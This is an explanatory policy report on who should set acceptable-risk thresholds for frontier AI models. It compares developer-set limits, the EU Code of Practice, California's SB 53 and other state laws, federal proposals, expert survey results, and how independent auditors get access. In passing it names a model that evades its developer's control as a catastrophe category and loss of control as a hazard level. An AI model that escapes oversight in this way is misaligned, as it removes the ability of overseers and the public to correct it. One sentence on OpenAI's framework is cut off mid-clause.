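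### The developer's conflict of interest

Suppose the flaw-finder's developer could release the model to everybody. The figures, in millions of pounds, are invented.

| | For the developer | For everyone together, including the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from sales | +30 | +30 |
| Further benefit to users | 0 | +20 |
| Damage from break-ins | −5 | −80 |
| Total | +25 | −30 |

The developer gains £25 million from a release that leaves society £30 million worse off, because the courts make it pay for only £5 million of the damage. Nobody knows the damage precisely, so this can happen without the developer lying, as long as it prefers the lower estimates.

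If the developer had to pay for all the damage, it would lose £50 million by releasing the model, which would solve the problem here. But full liability can also make a developer too cautious. If the damage were £40 million, the release would do £10 million more good than harm, but the developer would lose £10 million and refuse to release the model. Liability also deters less when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, as it would in a pandemic.

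A developer that sets its own limit can also change it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all loosened or removed written commitments, sometimes for defensible reasons. Newman and colleagues point out that food and drug regulators no longer let manufacturers alone judge whether their products are safe. They also say the AI industry's joint initiatives are not clearly independent, because leading developers provide nearly all the funding.

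The argument for letting developers set the limit is that they know the most about their models and can correct a bad threshold in days, whereas a bad limit in a law may last for years. The EU's threshold for training compute may already be such a limit. In Schuett and colleagues' 2024 public consultation, 14 of the 45 participants said that such thresholds can quickly become outdated, partly because developers find ways to train capable models with less computing power.

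Company limits also become outdated. OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that its Preparedness Framework had, but it could start rewriting the framework without waiting for a vote.

The developer is well placed to estimate the risk because it knows the model well. That knowledge is a much weaker reason to let the developer decide how many break-ins hospitals should tolerate, since the developer knows no more about that than the hospitals do.

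### The European Union's code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that could spread across the EU. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to do this. Measure 4.1 of the Code covers the decision to accept a risk.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, paraphrases the measure in a comparison of eight developers. Signatories must set clear, measurable thresholds for each systemic risk and explain how the thresholds guide their decisions. They must also justify why this approach ensures safety, and add safety margins in case the estimates are wrong or the safeguards fail.

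Each company therefore still chooses its own limit, as under the Seoul Commitments, but now has to defend the choice to a regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and require them to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether the Commission had used any of these powers by early December.

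If it does, the Commission will probably find a missing justification easier to challenge than a lenient limit. Suppose the flaw-finder's developer accepts five extra hospital break-ins a year and explains its reasoning carefully. The Commission may think five is too many, but the Code sets no number to compare it with, and the developer can ask why three would be right.

The Future of Life Institute's comparison shows how far developers were from meeting the measure in 2025. It found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul Commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu. The other five had frameworks but gave little justification for their thresholds:

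- OpenAI did not say how it had arrived at its thresholds.
- Google DeepMind said its thresholds came from "ongoing analysis" but gave no details.
- Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It kept a list of worrying capabilities, which it shared only with selected organisations.
- Meta withheld the details of its disaster scenarios so as not to help attackers.
- xAI set numerical limits. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty.

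xAI's limits are measurable, but the institute found that they were not tied to any scenario or any particular safeguard. A model that was dishonest in 49% of the tests would pass. So a company can satisfy the demand for a number without explaining why that number is safe.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how a disaster could happen might help somebody cause one. But secrecy keeps the public from checking the reasoning, so an official with access to the details has to check it instead.

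Several companies have since revised their documents. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and DeepSeek published a summary of its policy in December. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to show how it follows the Code, but the framework does not specify an acceptable probability of harm. Neither do the twelve frameworks that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded.

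A company can also produce the right kind of document without being safe. METR (2025) published an example framework, based mainly on the EU Code, that companies could copy. METR warned that the text might not fully comply with the Code and said it did not believe the text reduced risks to acceptable levels.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires advanced AI developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. It also sets up a way to report critical safety incidents and extends whistleblower protections.

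SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it does not limit the probability a developer may accept. One developer could accept a one-in-a-thousand chance and another only one in a million, and both could comply.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. In SB 53, California therefore chose to trust companies to design their own risk management, make them disclose the evidence behind it, and have public bodies check their claims. The slogan "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

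In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI accepts that the law holds companies to their own commitments. But it objects that the law provides no systematic way to find out whether companies keep them, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Holding companies to their promises may also encourage them to promise less. A developer that stops only 97% of attempts to misuse its model has broken a commitment to stop 99%, but it is much harder to show that a developer stopping only half has broken a commitment to "appropriate safeguards."

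Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and an experiment. They say California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They want the state to strengthen independent testing, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Because the law is meant to produce evidence, it will achieve little if companies report only what they choose to.

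New York and Illinois have followed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's legal summary, *United States*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that all three state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus around published frameworks.

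The Illinois audits address much of ARI's objection because auditors will regularly check what companies do. But if the auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they will have no grounds to object when the framework accepts too much risk.

### Proposals for limits that the government sets

On 18 November 2026, a four-person panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended going further by having the state, not the companies, set baseline standards. The panel also wants independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law.

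*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a nationwide US proposal, would also take the decision away from developers. National laboratories, the standards agency NIST, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The document names no sponsor or bill number, so it is a policy outline and not yet a bill that Congress could vote on.

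The proposal is modeled on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sets for laboratories. Under both systems, more dangerous material requires stricter precautions, regardless of who owns the facility. An AI version would apply OpenAI's High and Critical levels, or something like them, to every developer, and OpenAI could not rewrite them.

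The comparison is weaker for measurement. An inspector can weigh the plutonium in a building but can only estimate what a model can do, and new tools may change its capabilities after release. A pathogen also stays roughly as dangerous from year to year, while a model's danger depends on how well defenders have prepared. The agencies would have to revise the levels often, and if they didn't, the fear that limits won't be updated would be reasonable.

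A hazard scale also doesn't show how much risk has been accepted. If the flaw-finder belongs in level 3 and level 3 requires vetted users, somebody has judged that the risk that remains after vetting is acceptable. The public should be able to see how much risk that is.

Members of Congress have made several other proposals. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* covers the American AI Security Act, which would require government reviews before release. Its *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* covers Senator Maria Cantwell's outline. Anthropic has also shown lawmakers its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

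| Proposal | Who decides what is too dangerous | Who checks the developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, who could suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Independent organisations that the government licenses | Before the House, with changes under way |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA), case by case, under Commerce Department rules | The NSA | Before House committees |
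| Cantwell's framework | NIST, through risk-based standards | Government and independent testers and auditors | Outline |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Draft |
| Hazard-level proposal | Federal agencies | Federal examiners inside the companies | Outline |

Under Anthropic's draft law, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The draft uses SB 53's figures for this severity limit. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Charlie Bullock, a policy researcher, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

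The word "imminent", which the FRONTIER Act also uses, may matter more than the figures. An imminence test suits a hosted model, because a court can order the company to switch it off. But by the time an attack using open weights is imminent, thousands of people may have copies that no court can recall, so a limit for open weights has to apply before publication, when the danger may still look remote.

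Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If it didn't finish in time, the developer could go ahead. This deadline would protect companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would let through any model it didn't finish reviewing.

None of these proposals has become law. An executive order from June 2026 lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, but it explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author is reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

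Amodei has since gone beyond Anthropic's October draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that his 30 November outline includes safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, which would make the limit a red line.

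### What experts thought in 2024

Schuett and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford and the OECD, asked experts who should set the limits. They invited 379 people from the OECD's network of AI specialists and from AI research, and 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. About a quarter worked in academia, and slightly smaller shares in government, business and civil society. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

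| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Of all 98 statements, the one about companies alone had the lowest rating. The highest-rated was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), followed by one that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). The experts also agreed that governments should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44).

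They were more open to companies doing some of the checking. Having companies verify whether their own models exceed a threshold scored 0.79, only slightly below state bodies at 0.89. Accredited outside organisations scored highest, at 1.28.

Participants agreed less about how to choose the limit. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis each scored about 0.6. Matching the risks people already accept in everyday life, as Starr proposed, scored −0.02. Nearly a third of participants had no view on whether thresholds should be numerical. One of the most divisive questions was whether a capability threshold should ever stop development.

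Participants who worked in business often disagreed with the rest. On average, they opposed separate thresholds for open models (−0.42), while the others favoured them (0.52). They were neutral about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, the method Koessler and colleagues recommend (−0.08, compared with 0.70 for the others). Only about 25 participants worked in business, and not all of them worked for AI developers, so these differences are rough estimates.

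The public consultation ran from July to October 2024 and consisted of six open questions. Of its 45 participants, 12 stressed the importance of expert assessment in setting thresholds, and 8 stressed the importance of public consultation. Thirteen called for accountability and liability when a system exceeds a threshold.

The survey is good evidence that experts distrusted limits set by companies alone, because the rating is so low and the participants came from several sectors. It is weaker evidence for panels, because "stakeholder panel" sounds agreeable and the question didn't say who would make the final decision if the panel disagreed. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey may have given the impression that they were. The experts answered before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed their minds about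 how urgently governments should act.

### Access and independence

A checker needs enough access to find problems and enough independence to report them. The outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026 illustrate the difficulty of getting access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages.

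Assessors from Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any OpenAI employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

These restrictions matter because documents mostly show what the company already knows. An employee might tell an assessor that the flaw-finder's monitoring fails every weekend, but may not if a manager will hear about the conversation. But a company has good reason to protect its secrets, and even narrow access gives outsiders more than they had before.

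Letting developers pay their evaluators creates a subtler problem. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told California's Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Anthropic's draft would allow such payment as long as it didn't depend on the result. That removes the direct incentive to report a favorable result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the developer.

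Newsom's panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would deal with this incentive directly. The state would also license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise. The panel wants to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and protect whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees.

The hazard-level proposal would instead use government examiners with full access to models and facilities during development. The idea comes from the supervision of banks and nuclear plants. Because the government pays them, these examiners don't need future contracts from the company, but they may come to depend on its staff for explanations or hope for a job there.

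Qualified people are scarce, whoever employs them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves spread knowledge, but they also mean that developers, their critics and the state recruit from the same small group.

### Who has the right to accept the risk

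In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that decisions about which AI risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. The first of the ten gaps it lists in British policy is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The AI Security Institute tests models, but only with the companies' cooperation, and it has no power to act when its assessment differs from a company's.

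The committee's argument is about consent. Patients whose hospital might lose power have not agreed to the risk. Although they cannot vote out a developer's board, they can at least vote out a government that accepts too much risk on their behalf or denies them a useful tool.

An elected government won't necessarily set a careful limit. President Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", so his administration might well choose a more lenient limit than Anthropic would. Governments can also act unpredictably. CNA reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. A published limit would let developers know in advance what would lead to such an order.

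An independent body of specialists would be steadier and less exposed to lobbying. It could judge whether a given test score means that a novice could make a weapon, which few ministers could do. But expertise doesn't give its members the right to decide that forty repairs justify one extra hospital break-in. HSE took much the same view in 1988, when it left the final judgment about tolerable risk to the people who bear it.

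The experts in the survey rated input from the most affected people at 1.04 and input from the general public at 0.66, the lowest of the six groups. Some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge. That is a fair objection to asking voters where to set a capability threshold, but they can still say how much harm they would accept for which benefits. The 2025 Australian survey suggests that their answers depend on the question, so a group of citizens who heard evidence from hospitals, developers and security experts would probably give more useful advice than a poll.

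In the most defensible arrangement, an elected government would consult the public and then set the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. Developers would propose capability thresholds and estimate the risk of each model. Independent specialists would check the thresholds and the estimates, and a regulator could stop a release. Developers could still change their thresholds quickly, but not the amount of risk that the thresholds allow.

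The survey offers only weak support for this. The experts were evenly divided on a statement about governments and companies setting thresholds together, which gave the example of governments fixing the outer bounds while companies fill in the details. A practical objection is that a developer can usually find a risk estimate that passes, so the checkers would need authority to reject an estimate or require a larger safety margin.

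National governments also can't give consent for everyone a model might harm. The British committee notes that American and Chinese firms, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. If an American regulator approved the flaw-finder and a gang used it to attack a hospital in Leeds, the patients would have had no more say than if the developer had decided alone. The committee is gathering evidence on a possible international convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.
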